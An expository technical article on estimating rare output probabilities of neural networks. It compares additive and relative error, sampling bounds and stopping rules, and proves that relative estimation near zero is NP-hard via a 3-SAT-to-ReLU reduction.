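# Additive and multiplicative error in estimating very small output probabilities of neural networks

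## The quantity to be estimated and the two kinds of error

The failure probability of a neural network is the chance that an input drawn at random from a stated distribution makes the network produce a specified output, such as instructions for building a weapon or a command that deletes a user's files. Even a probability of one in a hundred million can matter when a widely used system answers a great many queries. Developers can rarely compute the probability exactly, so they estimate it, and there are two ways to measure the estimate's error. Additive error is the difference between the estimate and the true value. Relative error, also called multiplicative error, is the factor by which they differ. For a probability of one in three, the choice between the two hardly matters. Near zero, the two errors can be very different in size, and so can the amount of computation needed to keep each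 one small. Random sampling keeps the additive error small with a number of test runs that does not depend on the network's size. Keeping the relative error small for every network, including those whose failure probability is at or near zero, is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as many problems for which nobody has found an efficient general method.

### The failure probability

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, build the definition from a network M, a distribution D over its inputs, and a property C that equals 1 when an output is of the unwanted kind and 0 otherwise. The failure probability is

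p = Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], where x is a random input from D.

The formula assumes that M always gives the same output for the same input. Language models usually do not, because they pick each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random. Wu and Hilton remove the randomness by always taking the most probable token. One can instead treat the random seed as another input, as Ray and Thakkar (2026) do for ordinary software in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* Then p averages over the program's random choices as well as its users' inputs.

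The property C must be defined exactly, and "harmful" is too vague. Wu and Hilton suggest using a second model as a judge. The judge receives the output with a fixed question, such as whether a piece of code contains bugs, and C is 1 if its reply ends in "yes". Then p measures how often the judge answers yes, which matches the rate of buggy code only to the extent that the judge is reliable.

A model's failure rate depends on the input distribution D as well as on the network, though people often leave D out when they discuss it. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) defines the failure probability as the long-run share of wrong responses when inputs arrive with the frequencies of the system's actual operation. Ray and Thakkar give an example in which a safety monitor receives whole numbers and a fault can fire only when the number is 50 or more. Their distribution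 has an average of 10 and makes large numbers exponentially rare, so only 0.9^49 of the inputs, about 0.57%, reach the faulty region, and the failure rate cannot exceed that. If the same kind of distribution had an average of 100, the share for the same program would be 0.99^49, or 61%.

A network can show a more extreme version of this. Suppose it misbehaves only when 27 particular bits of its input form one pattern. If those bits are fair coin flips, p is 2^−27, or about 7.5×10^−9. If somebody who knows the pattern writes the inputs, p is 1. Wu and Hilton give this kind of shift as a main reason for studying rare outputs, since an adversary who uses a jailbreak (a prompt built to get around a model's training) is in effect changing the input distribution. They also consider making D wide enough to give at least a small weight to every input that could occur in deployment. This helps in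 finding out whether a behaviour can occur, but the resulting p can no longer be converted into a number of failures per day.

A single failing input, or witness, proves that p is above zero if D gives that input any weight, but it proves little else. Ray and Thakkar distinguish verification, where one asks whether any input fails, from reliability estimation, where one asks how much weight D puts on the failing inputs.

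### A network that fails once in a hundred million inputs

Suppose a network has p = 10^−8. Before release, its developers run it on 10^6 random inputs from D. After release, users send it 10^9 queries a day, which we assume for simplicity also follow D.

The test shows no failures with probability (1 − 10^−8)^1,000,000 ≈ e^−0.01 ≈ 99%. The developers' estimate, the observed share of failures, is therefore almost certainly 0, but users then meet an average of 10^9 × 10^−8 = 10 failures a day.

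In the remaining 1% of cases, the test nearly always shows exactly one failure, so the estimate is 10^−6 and the developers expect a thousand failures a day, which is a hundred times too many. With a million runs, the observed share can only be 0, 10^−6, 2×10^−6 and so on, and the true probability lies between the first two of these values.

Wu and Hilton point out that when p is far below 1/n, the average over n samples is almost always 0, so it cannot distinguish 10^−10 from 10^−20. At a billion queries a day, a probability of 10^−10 means a failure every ten days on average, while 10^−20 means one about every 270 million years.

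### Additive error, relative error and one-sided bounds

Write v for the estimate. An additive guarantee has a tolerance ε and a confidence parameter δ:

Pr[ |v − p| ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ.

Older papers call additive error absolute or interval error. The probability here is over the estimator's random choices, usually of test inputs, while p is fixed, even if unknown. With δ = 0.05, many repetitions of the whole procedure would miss the stated tolerance in at most one run in twenty. A textbook treatment of *Probabilistic Inference* separates such probabilistic bounds from guaranteed bounds, which always contain the true value and correspond to δ = 0.

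In the example, the estimate 0 is off by 10^−8. This is well within ε = 3×10^−6, the 95% upper confidence limit on p after a million tests without a failure, so the estimate is correct in the additive sense. But it is also compatible with every p from 0 to 3×10^−6, which means anywhere from 0 to 3,000 failures a day.

A relative guarantee has a tolerance r in place of ε:

Pr[ p/(1+r) ≤ v ≤ p(1+r) ] ≥ 1 − δ.

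*Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) uses this form, which can also be stated as requiring an estimate within a factor c = 1 + r of the truth. With r = 1, an acceptable estimate for the example lies between 0.5×10^−8 and 2×10^−8, and the developers would forecast between 5 and 20 failures a day. The condition is symmetric. If v is within a factor c of p, then p is within a factor c of v, so the true probability must lie between v/c and cv.

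The estimate 0 fails this test for every r, because p/(1+r) is positive whenever p is. In that sense its relative error is unbounded. *A Randomized Approximation Algorithm for Probabilistic Inference on Bayesian Belief Networks* (Chavez and Cooper, 1990) instead defines relative error as the gap between the estimate and the true value, divided by the true value, |v − p|/p. Its example uses a 5% tolerance with δ = 0.1, so the error exceeds 5% in at most a tenth of the runs. At that tolerance the two definitions nearly agree, since this one allows estimates down to 0.950p and the factor test allows them down to 0.952p. At a 100% tolerance, however, an estimator that always returned 0 would meet the paper's guarantee for every network, because |0 − p|/p equals 1.

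Bounding the relative error is a stronger requirement than bounding the additive error. An estimate within a factor 1 + r of p has an additive error of at most r × p, so in the example an estimate within a factor of two has an additive error below 10^−8, about 300 times smaller than 3×10^−6. A small additive error does not guarantee a small relative error. Leland and Choi (2025) prove this for whole probability distributions in *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Probabilistic Circuits*. They measure closeness by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. However small this distance is, the ratio of the two probabilities can be arbitrarily large for some event.

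Often a developer needs only one side. An upper bound U and a lower bound L satisfy

Pr[ p ≤ U ] ≥ 1 − δ and Pr[ p ≥ L ] ≥ 1 − δ.

In the example, U = 3×10^−6 is a valid upper bound although it is 300 times the true value. Validity alone is easy to achieve, since U = 1 and L = 0 are always valid bounds. For two-sided intervals, Ray and Thakkar require both Pr[L ≤ p ≤ U] ≥ 1 − δ and a width U − L of at most 2ε. The interval from 0 to 1 meets the first requirement and a bare guess meets the second, but it is difficult to meet both with few runs. Ray and Thakkar also show that an estimated failure rate of 0.003 does not by itself tell a certifier how confidently to conclude that the program breaks a limit of 0.001, because the estimate might have come from 3 failures in a thousand runs or from 30,000 in ten million.

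### Products and quotients

Most safety calculations use more than one probability. Suppose a network produces a bad output with probability p, and a monitor misses a fraction m of the bad outputs. The probability that the network produces a bad output and the monitor misses it is p × m. If one estimate is within a factor of 2 of p and the other is within a factor of 1.5 of m, their product is within a factor of 3 of p × m, and their quotient is within a factor of 3 of p/m. The chance that at least one estimate misses its tolerance is at most the sum of the two δs.

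A product of many factors can also be estimated accurately if the relative error in each factor is small enough. Dagum and Chavez (1993), in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks*, use this for Bayesian networks, which write a joint probability as a product of conditional ones. They break a small probability into k factors, each at least one half and therefore easy to estimate by sampling. They estimate each factor to relative error r/k, and the errors add up to about r. For example, if each of ten factors has an error of 1%, the product is off by a factor of at most 1.01^10 ≈ 1.105, an error of about 10.5%.

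If two estimates, both between 0 and 1, are off by at most ε₁ and ε₂, their product is off by at most ε₁ + ε₂, though this bound may be far larger than the product itself. For a quotient of two small numbers, additive error gives no useful bound. Suppose the developers patch the network, p falls from 10^−8 to 10^−9, and they want to know how much the patch reduced failures. A million tests before and a million after will most likely give estimates of 0 and 0, and 0/0 is undefined. If another method gave 10^−6 before and 2×10^−6 after, both estimates would be correct to additive error 3×10^−6, but their ratio would wrongly suggest that the patch doubled the failures.

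Conditional probabilities are quotients of this kind, since Pr[A given B] = Pr[A and B] / Pr[B]. For example, the share of all failures that comes from prompts in one language is such a quotient, with p as the denominator. Dagum and Chavez describe the difficulty for older sampling algorithms, which estimate the numerator and the denominator separately and need very many trials when B is rare. Leland and Choi show that the choice of algorithm is not the only cause. If two distributions are within ε in total variation distance, they agree on the probability of every event to within ε, but their conditional probabilities can still be very different. For example, let B be an event with probability 10^−8 under both distributions. Suppose that A always happens when B does under the first distribution and never does under the second, and that the two agree on everything else. Their total variation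 distance is only 10^−8, but Pr[A given B] is 1 under the first and 0 under the second.

### Satisfiability, NP-hardness and "unless NP ⊆ RP"

A relative guarantee, unlike an additive one, requires the estimate to be exactly 0 when p = 0 and positive when p is positive. So any method that achieves relative error for every network also determines, up to its confidence, whether D can produce an input on which the network fails. Complexity theory classifies yes/no questions like this one, about whether something exists in a space too large to search.

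P is the class of yes/no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. NP is the class of problems for which a proposed solution is quick to check, whether or not it is quick to find. The standard example is satisfiability: given a logical formula, is there a setting of its true/false variables that makes it true? Take

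(a or b) and (not a or c) and (not b or not c).

Only two of the eight possible settings satisfy the formula. One sets a and c to true and b to false, and the other sets b to true and a and c to false. Adding the conditions (a or not b) and (not a or b) forces a and b to be equal, which rules out both solutions and makes the formula unsatisfiable. With three variables one can try all eight settings, but with a hundred there are about 1.3×10^30. A single satisfying setting proves that a formula is satisfiable, but no comparably short proof is known for every unsatisfiable formula.

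A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Satisfiability is NP-hard and belongs to NP. Nobody has proved that P and NP are different, but Chavez and Cooper write that the vast majority of theoreticians believe they are. If so, no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm.

That belief by itself covers only algorithms that make no random choices, and nearly all estimators of p make them. For randomized methods, the usual statement is that a task is impossible in polynomial time "unless NP ⊆ RP". RP is the class of yes/no problems with a fast randomized algorithm that always returns no when the true answer is no, and returns yes at least half of the time when the true answer is yes. The probability that twenty independent runs all miss a true yes is therefore below one in a million. If NP were contained in RP, repeated runs of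 a fast randomized algorithm could decide satisfiability with very little chance of error. Huggins explains that this is unlikely because complexity theorists expect that randomness adds no real power here, so that P = RP, and that P and NP differ.

These hardness results concern the worst case. If P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, no algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem quickly, but many instances may still be easy. *Probabilistic Inference* makes this point about computing probabilities in Bayesian networks, which often have structure that an algorithm can exploit. A neural network that ignores its input has p equal to 0 or 1, and one run shows which. NP-hardness leaves open whether the networks people train resemble that one or the formulas with a hundred variables.

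## What random sampling guarantees and what it costs

The simplest estimator runs the network on n inputs drawn independently from D and returns the share v of runs that fail. The number of runs it needs depends on the kind of guarantee the developers want, and for small p this number differs by many orders of magnitude between guarantees.

### Hoeffding's bound

Let X_i be 1 if run i fails and 0 otherwise. Each X_i equals 1 with probability p, so their average v has mean p. Hoeffding's bound limits the chance that v lands far from p. For any positive number t, the event v − p ≥ ε is the same as the event that exp(t × Σ(X_i − p)) is at least exp(tnε). A quantity that is never negative reaches a given level with probability at most its mean divided by that level. Since the runs are independent, the mean of the exponential is a product of n equal factors, and Hoeffding showed that each factor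 is at most exp(t²/8) for any quantity confined to an interval of length 1. Therefore

Pr[ v − p ≥ ε ] ≤ exp( n(t²/8 − tε) ).

The right side is smallest at t = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2nε²). The same argument covers estimates that are too low, so

Pr[ |v − p| ≥ ε ] ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right side equal to δ and solving for n gives

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 this is 18,445 runs. The derivation uses nothing about the network except that each run either fails or does not, so a network with a trillion parameters needs as many runs as one with ten, though each run takes more compute. Making ε ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many runs. Lowering δ from 0.05 to one in a million, with ε still at 0.01, raises the count only to about 72,500.

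No other way of choosing test inputs does much better than random sampling across all networks. In *Lower Bounds for Sampling Algorithms for Estimating the Average*, Canetti, Even and Goldreich (1994) consider any algorithm that estimates the average of an unknown function by querying it at points of its choice. They compare functions whose average is ½ + ε with functions whose average is ½ − ε. An accurate algorithm must usually tell the two groups apart, but the values it observes have nearly the same distribution in both unless it makes on the order of 1/ε² queries. Their lower bound is ln(1/(8e√π δ)) / (4ε²) queries. At ε = 0.01 and δ = 10^−6, this is about 25,400, roughly a third of the number from Hoeffding's bound. The formula is negative when δ is above about 0.026, so it gives no bound for 95% confidence.

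### Tests without a failure

That lower bound comes from functions with averages near one half, where single outcomes vary the most. The standard deviation of v is √(p(1−p)/n), which shrinks as p approaches 0. With p = 10^−4 and 18,445 runs, it is about 0.00007, less than a hundredth of the 0.01 tolerance.

When p is at most ε, far fewer runs are enough. The estimate cannot fall short of p by more than ε, because v is never negative. A Chernoff bound that is sharper for rare events limits the chance of overshooting by ε to exp(−0.386nε). About 2.6 × ln(1/δ)/ε runs are then enough, or 776 for the same ε and δ, and this number grows as 1/ε instead of 1/ε².

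There is a catch. Developers who already knew that p was at most ε could report 0 without running anything, since 0 would be within ε of the truth. What they need the runs for is to establish that p is small, and a test without failures does this directly. A network with failure probability p passes n independent runs with probability (1−p)^n. If p is larger than some limit U, this is less than (1−U)^n. Choosing U so that (1−U)^n = δ gives

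U = 1 − δ^(1/n) ≤ ln(1/δ)/n.

If none of n runs fails, the 95% upper limit on the failure probability is about 3/n, since ln(1/δ) is 2.996 for δ = 0.05. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 299 runs without a failure, and lowering it to 10^−9 takes about three billion. No finite number of runs brings it to 0. The limit rises to about 4.7/n if one run fails and 6.3/n if two fail.

The bound assumes that the developers fix n beforehand and run the test once. A network with p = 0.01 passes a test of 299 inputs about 5% of the time. If its developers keep drawing fresh sets of 299 inputs until the network passes, they have a better than even chance of succeeding within fourteen tries.

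### The cost of relative error

A relative guarantee depends on the standard deviation of v divided by p. For small p, this ratio is about 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of failures. With a hundred expected failures, the typical error is about 10% of p, whether that takes a thousand runs or a trillion.

The zero-one estimator theorem turns this into a guarantee. As Dagum and Chavez state it, an estimate has relative error r with confidence 1 − δ after

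N = 4 ln(2/δ) / (p r²)

runs. For p = 10^−9, r = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, N is about 5.9×10^10. The expected number of failures in those runs, N × p, is 59, and it would be 59 for any other p at the same r and δ. The constant 4 leaves some slack. Huber (2022), in *Tight relative estimation in the mean of Bernoulli random variables*, uses the normal approximation to argue that a constant of about 2 should be both necessary and sufficient, which would halve the cost but leave the factor 1/p in place.

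The formula for N contains p, which is what the developers are trying to estimate. Dagum and Chavez call this a circular definition. The usual solution is to substitute a lower bound for p, but a poor lower bound makes the number of runs enormous. Dagum and Chavez write that for Bayesian networks with n unobserved variables, the best bound one can compute is in many cases only on the order of 2^−n. Neural networks have the same problem. If D gives equal weight to every string of 100 bits, then p is either 0 or at least 2^−100, and using 2^−100 as the bound gives 7.5×10^31 runs, which is 59 times the number of possible inputs. Dagum and Chavez add that for Bayesian networks it is NP-hard even to determine whether N is finite, because N is finite exactly when the probability is above zero.

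### Sampling until enough failures appear

One can avoid the circularity by fixing the number of failures instead of the number of runs. Dagum, Karp and colleagues (1995), in *An optimal algorithm for Monte Carlo estimation*, address the case in which nothing is known in advance about the quantity to be estimated except that it lies between 0 and 1. For failures that either happen or do not, Huber describes their method as a stopping rule. It computes

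k = 1 + 4(e−2)(1+r) ln(2/δ)/r², rounded up,

runs the network until k failures have appeared, and divides by the total number of runs T. (The original returns k/T, and Huber uses (k−1)/T.)

The number of runs from one failure to the next has mean 1/p and a standard deviation just below 1/p. The average of k such counts has the same mean and a standard deviation of about 1/(p√k), so its relative error is about 1/√k. This does not depend on p, so the developers can choose k without knowing p.

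For r = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, k is 65. Huber uses the looser definition of relative error, |v − p|/p, but the difference doesn't matter here because, with 65 failures and a small p, Chernoff bounds put the chance that the estimate is off by more than a factor of 1.5 below 1%.

The number of runs the rule requires depends on the network's failure probability p. The rule stops after about 6,500 runs at p = 0.01 and after about 6.5×10^10 at p = 10^−9. At p = 0 it never stops, and after many runs without a failure the developers cannot tell whether failures are rare or impossible.

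Later work has lowered k. Huber's Gamma Bernoulli Approximation Scheme replaces each gap of G runs with the sum of G independent random numbers from the exponential distribution with mean 1. That sum is exponentially distributed with mean 1/p, so the ratio of p to the final estimate has a known distribution that is the same for every p, and a computer can find the smallest sufficient k in advance. For a 10% error at δ = 0.01, this k is 661, compared with 1,676 from the formula of Dagum and colleagues. Huber's 2022 method saves up to a further factor of 1/(1−p), which is tenfold when p is 0.9 but negligible when p is 10^−6.

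These refinements don't change the dependence on p, and Gajek, Niemiro and Pokarowski (2013) proved that no such refinement can. If a method keeps its root-mean-square relative error below r for every success probability, then as p goes to 0 its average number of draws must grow at least as fast as 1/(p r²), up to a factor that tends to 1 as r goes to 0. Sampling until a fixed number of successes have occurred achieves this bound.

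A graded score does not help much either. Suppose a judge rates each output's harmfulness between 0 and 1, with mean μ and variance σ². The general algorithm of Dagum and colleagues needs a number of runs proportional to max(σ², rμ)/(r²μ²). For scores that are always 0 or 1, σ² is close to μ when μ is small, so the number of runs is again proportional to 1/(μr²). If the scores hardly vary, it is proportional to 1/(rμ) instead. The factor 1/μ remains because sampling cannot rule out very rare outputs with scores near 1, which could account for a large part of the mean.

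### The lower bound for black-box methods

All the methods so far draw their inputs from D. A tester could instead choose each input based on earlier outputs, but with access only to outputs, the tester would still need on the order of 1/p queries.

To prove this, take a network A that never fails. Divide its inputs into 1/p blocks, each with weight p under D. Pick one block uniformly at random, and let network B fail on every input in that block and agree with A everywhere else, so B's failure probability is exactly p. Run the same method on both networks with the same random choices. Until the method queries an input in the failing block, it receives identical outputs from A and B, so its next query is the same for both. The n inputs it queries on A lie in at most n blocks, so the chance that these include the failing block is at most np. Otherwise, the method returns the same estimate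 for A and B.

A relative guarantee requires the estimate to be 0 for A with probability at least 1 − δ, and positive for B with probability at least 1 − δ. But the method returns 0 on B whenever it returns 0 on A and misses the failing block, which happens with probability at least 1 − δ − np. This probability must not exceed δ, so

n ≥ (1 − 2δ)/p.

At δ = 0.05 the bound is 0.9/p queries, or 900 million for p = 10^−9. Plain sampling finds a failure with 95% probability after about 3/p queries, so in the worst case choosing inputs cleverly reduces the number of queries by at most a factor of about 3.3. The proof also covers importance sampling and splitting, which steer the sampling towards failures, as long as they use only outputs, because B's outputs outside the failing block don't reveal where the block is. The argument doesn't apply to additive guarantees, since 0 is an acceptable estimate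 for both networks whenever p is at most ε.

The bound applies to methods that use only the network's inputs and outputs. For some networks, examining the weights makes the problem trivial. For example, the network described earlier misbehaves only when 27 fair-coin bits of its input form one pattern, so anyone who reads that pattern off the weights knows that p = 2^−27. Plain sampling cannot use that knowledge, and according to lecture notes from the University of Washington, it needs about 2^n/(r²|S|) draws for a logical formula on n variables with |S| satisfying settings. For this network, the zero-one estimator theorem gives a sample size of 7.9×10^9 runs at r = 0.5 and δ = 0.05.

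The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, has made beating sampling its main goal for this reason. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a detector that reports a catastrophe only if three independent conditions hold, each with probability 10^−6. Sampling would need roughly 10^18 runs to estimate the product of 10^−18, while estimating each condition separately would take about 3 million runs in total, by ARC's count. That count is optimistic, since each condition would occur only about once in a million runs. Estimating each probability to within a factor of 1.5 takes 59 million runs per condition and gives the product to within a factor of about 3.4, but this is still a tiny fraction of 10^18 runs. The saving depends on knowing that the conditions are independent, which is a fact about the inside of the network that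 can't be learned from its outputs alone in any feasible number of runs.

ARC's formal target is more modest. It asks for an estimator that takes as long as 1/ε² runs of the network and has a squared error of at most ε² times the variance of a single output. For failures with probability p, that variance is p(1−p), so an estimator that only just met the target would have a typical error of about ε√p when p is small. As a fraction of p this is ε/√p, which is small only if the time allowed is well above that of 1/p runs. An estimator that merely matches sampling therefore has as much difficulty with rare failures as sampling does. ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling on every network would greatly outperform it on highly structured networks, such as trained ones.

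### Relative error above a floor

Much of the cost of a relative guarantee comes from failure probabilities too small to matter to anyone. If the developers choose a floor τ and ask for relative error only when p is at least τ, they can put τ into the zero-one estimator theorem in place of p:

N = 4 ln(2/δ) / (τ r²).

For τ = 10^−6, r = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, this is 5.9×10^7 runs. If p is at least 10^−6, the estimate is within a factor of 1.5 of p with at least 95% confidence. If p is below 10^−6, the estimate exceeds 1.5×10^−6 with probability below 0.2%.

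The developers do not know whether p is above the floor, so they have to infer this from the estimate. An estimate above 1.5×10^−6, which here means at least 89 failures, indicates that p is above the floor and that the relative guarantee applies. With a lower estimate, they can say only that p is at most 1.5 × 1.5×10^−6, or 2.25×10^−6, which is what "around τ or less" means at these settings.

The stopping rule can give the same guarantee with fewer runs when failures are common. Developers can run the network until it has failed 65 times or completed 10^8 runs, whichever comes first. With p = 10^−3, they finish after about 65,000 runs. If p is at or above the floor of 10^−6, the chance of reaching the cap with fewer than 65 failures is below 0.1%, so reaching it is strong evidence that p is under the floor.

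The following table compares three guarantees near a threshold of 10^−6, all at δ = 0.05.

| Guarantee | Formula | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| p is at most 10^−6, provided that no run fails | ln(1/δ)/τ | 3.0×10^6 |
| Estimate within a factor of 1.5 if p is at least 10^−6 | 4 ln(2/δ)/(τr²) | 5.9×10^7 |
| Estimate within 5×10^−7 of p for every p from 0 to 1 | ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) | 7.4×10^12 |

The zero-failure test needs one-twentieth as many runs as the floor guarantee, but it often rejects networks that are well under the threshold. For example, a network with p = 10^−7 has a 26% chance of failing at least once in three million runs and being rejected. The sample count from Hoeffding's inequality is so large because it also covers values of p near one half, where half a millionth is a very tight tolerance.

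In some problems the structure of the system sets a floor on p, so nobody has to choose one. Another set of University of Washington notes gives the example of a communication network whose links fail at random, where p is the probability that the network breaks apart. If each link fails independently with probability 0.01, and the smallest set of links whose loss disconnects the network has three members, then p is at least 0.01³ = 10^−6, and 5.9×10^7 simulated networks are enough to estimate it within a factor of 1.5. Developers of neural networks do not usually have a bound of this kind, so they have to choose τ and give up a relative guarantee for probabilities below it.

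### Random bits and the circuit acceptance probability problem

The additive guarantee takes few runs because the test inputs are random. The simplest version draws 18,445 independent inputs of 1,000 bits each, which takes more than 18 million random bits. Canetti and colleagues prove that, for the same input length, ε and δ, a method exists that uses 21,910 runs and only 1,011 random bits, and that no method with that many runs can work with fewer than 988 bits. Their proof does not construct the method, but they cite a construction by Goldreich and Wigderson that also needs few random bits beyond the length of one input.

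A deterministic estimator must use the network's internal description to give even an additive guarantee. A deterministic black-box method queries the same fixed list of inputs whenever the outputs are harmless. It therefore cannot distinguish a network that never fails from one that fails on every input outside that list, for which p is close to 1.

Whether such an estimator can be efficient is an open problem, and complexity theorists study it for Boolean circuits. A circuit is a fixed arrangement of and, or and not gates that maps a string of bits to 0 or 1, and neural networks can represent any circuit. *Algorithmic Approaches to Lower Bounds* (Tell, 2025) defines one version of the circuit acceptance probability problem, in which an algorithm must answer yes if a given circuit outputs 1 on every input and no if it outputs 1 on at most half of them. Either answer is allowed for circuits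 in between, and the two thresholds can be set elsewhere. The problem is easy with random bits, because a circuit of the second kind will output 0 on at least one of twenty random inputs with a probability above 99.9999%. Nobody knows a deterministic polynomial-time algorithm that handles every circuit.

Such an algorithm would imply that P = BPP. BPP is the class of yes/no problems that some randomized polynomial-time algorithm answers correctly with probability at least 2/3 on every input. Once the input is fixed, the randomized algorithm's answer depends only on its random bits, and a polynomial-size circuit can compute the answer from those bits. The circuit outputs 1 on at least two thirds of the bit strings if the right answer is yes, and on at most one third if it is no. A deterministic estimate of that fraction with additive error 0.1 is accurate enough to distinguish the two cases,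 so every problem in BPP would have a deterministic polynomial-time algorithm.

A proof of P = BPP might not provide a deterministic estimator, even though an estimator would prove P = BPP. Tell's equivalence is with prBPP = prP, which is slightly stronger than P = BPP because it also covers problems where, as here, some inputs do not count. *Efficiently approximable real-valued functions* (Kabanets, Rackoff and Cook, 2000) constructs an artificial setting in which all algorithms can consult the same extra source of answers. In that setting, P = BPP holds, but deterministic additive estimation for all circuits is still impossible in polynomial time.

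Most complexity theorists expect the answer to be yes. Gill, who first defined BPP, conjectured that it was larger than P, but according to *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026) an overwhelming number of computer scientists now believe that the two are equal. The main reason is a link between randomness and hardness. Tell notes that prBPP = prP follows if some problem solvable in exponential time requires circuits of size 2^(0.01n) on inputs of length n, for all large n. This assumption is plausible, but *A Theory for Probabilistic Polynomial-Time Reasoning* (2026) lists both prBPP = prP and the circuit bounds as open despite enormous efforts. Tell also proves that a deterministic algorithm for the circuit problem would establish lower bounds on circuit size for problems in NP, which would be a breakthrough in its own right.

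No efficient method is known for even the weaker aim of a randomized estimator that, with high probability, returns the same number on every run for any given circuit. *Promise Problems Meet Pseudodeterminism* (2021) studies such algorithms. Rounding the sample average to the nearest hundredth usually gives a consistent answer, but if p lies on the border between two rounded values, such as 0.125, repeated runs will return 0.12 and 0.13 about equally often. An efficient algorithm that avoided this problem for all circuits would make it possible to give every randomized approximation algorithm a reproducible output.

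ARC's target also bears on determinism, because ARC wants its estimators to reason from the network's structure, which in practice mostly means avoiding random samples. Meeting the target would not by itself solve the circuit problem. ARC allows the estimator a short explanation of the network, which somebody must first find, and requires accuracy only on average over a random part of the input. In 2025 ARC reported an estimator of this kind, then unpublished, for the probability that a one-layer network with random weights outputs all zeros.

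In everyday testing, developers already use far fewer random bits than the theory assumes. Their software uses a pseudorandom generator, which deterministically expands a short seed into a long sequence of numbers. Sample averages computed this way behave as Hoeffding's bound predicts, although nobody has proved that any efficient generator works for every circuit.

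## Why relative error near zero is as hard as satisfiability

The lower bound of about 1/p runs applies to methods that use only a network's outputs, so it doesn't rule out a fast estimator that also uses the weights. No such estimator with bounded relative error exists unless P = NP, because a logical formula can be translated into a neural network whose failure probability is above zero exactly when the formula has a solution. Any estimator with bounded relative error distinguishes a zero probability from a positive one, so a fast one would quickly determine whether the formula has a solution.

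### From a formula to a network

Satisfiability stays NP-hard even when restricted to 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses that must all hold, and each clause joins three literals (variables or their negations) with "or".

Give the network one input bit per variable, 1 for true and 0 for false. A plain literal then has the value x, and a negated one has the value 1 − x. For each clause j the network has one hidden unit,

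u_j = ReLU(1 − sum of the three literals in clause j),

where ReLU(t), a standard activation function, is t if t is positive and 0 otherwise. If at least one literal is true, the sum is 1 or more and u_j is 0. If all three are false, u_j is 1. The output unit is

y = ReLU(1 − sum of all the u_j),

which is 1 if the input breaks no clause and 0 otherwise. Negations need no extra units, since they only flip the sign of a weight and shift the bias. The clause (a or not b or c), for example, becomes ReLU(−a + b − c).

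Let D be uniform over all strings of n bits, and count y = 1 as the failure. Then

p = (number of satisfying settings) / 2^n.

A clause that mentions three variables a, b and c is false for exactly one of their eight settings. For (a or b or c) that setting is 000, and for (not a or b or c) it is 100. A network built from these two clauses outputs 0 on those two inputs and 1 on the other six, so p = 6/8. There are eight such clauses, one for each setting. If the formula contains all of them except (not a or not b or not c), only 111 satisfies it and p = 1/8. Adding that clause rules out 111, so p = 0.

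This matters little in practice for eight inputs, but a formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses gives a network with 401 units, which is very small by current standards. If the formula has exactly one solution, p is 2^−100, about 7.9×10^−31, and if it has none, p is 0.

### What a relative estimator would have to decide

A relative guarantee forces the estimate v to be 0 when p = 0 and positive when p is positive. We can therefore tell whether the formula is satisfiable by running the estimator on this network and checking whether v is 0. This works even if the estimate may be off by a factor of 2^1000, so a polynomial-time estimator with any finite factor r would decide 3-SAT in polynomial time.

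A randomized estimator may miss its guarantee with probability δ, so the check can err in both directions, whereas an RP algorithm must never answer yes wrongly. Searching for the solution itself fixes this. The algorithm runs the estimator on the full network and answers no if v is 0. Otherwise it sets the first variable to true, which only changes some biases, and runs the estimator again. If v is now 0, it sets the variable to false instead. After doing the same for the remaining variables, it runs the network once on the resulting setting and answers yes only if y = 1, which rules out a wrong yes. With n = 100 and δ = 0.05, repeating each estimate nine times and taking a majority vote on whether v is 0 keeps the chance of missing a solution below 1%. A fast relative estimator, randomized or not, would therefore imply NP ⊆ RP.

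With the same procedure, a red team could use such an estimator to find a failing input in about n calls whenever a network on n input bits had one. In 1990, Gregory Cooper used a reduction from 3-SAT to prove that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. Conditional probabilities are harder to approximate, because even additive approximation is NP-hard for them, as Dagum and Luby later proved.

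Relative error is also not much harder than satisfiability. *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations* (Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi, 2019) reviews algorithms that count a formula's solutions to within a factor in randomized polynomial time, provided they can call a satisfiability solver. It also gives an algorithm for telling a formula with at least K solutions from one with well under K/4. The algorithm adds about log₂ K random parity constraints, each requiring that a random subset of the variables contain an even (or an odd) number of trues. Each constraint removes about half of the solutions. The algorithm then uses the solver to check whether any solution is left. If the formula had at least K solutions, at least one survives more than half of the time, and if it had well under K/4, one survives less than half of the time. Repeating the test and taking a majority vote therefore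 distinguishes the two cases. The method also works for a network on bits with fixed-precision arithmetic, because its computation can be written as a formula, but for a large language model that formula would be enormous.

### Looser requests that stay hard

A developer may want only an upper bound U on p. If U must satisfy p ≤ U ≤ c × p for some finite c, then U is 0 exactly when p is 0. Computing U therefore also determines whether p is 0, which is as hard as satisfiability. The zero-failure bound avoids this difficulty because it does not limit the ratio of U to p.

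Allowing a larger error factor does not make the problem easier. Suppose we make k copies of the network, give each its own independent input, and add a unit that outputs 1 only if all the copies do. The joined network's failure probability is p^k. Taking the k-th root of an estimate of p^k that is within a factor c gives an estimate of p within a factor c^(1/k). With ten copies, a factor of 1,000 becomes about 2, and with a hundred copies it becomes about 1.07. The joined network is only k times as large, so a coarse estimator that runs in polynomial time can be turned into a fine one that also does.

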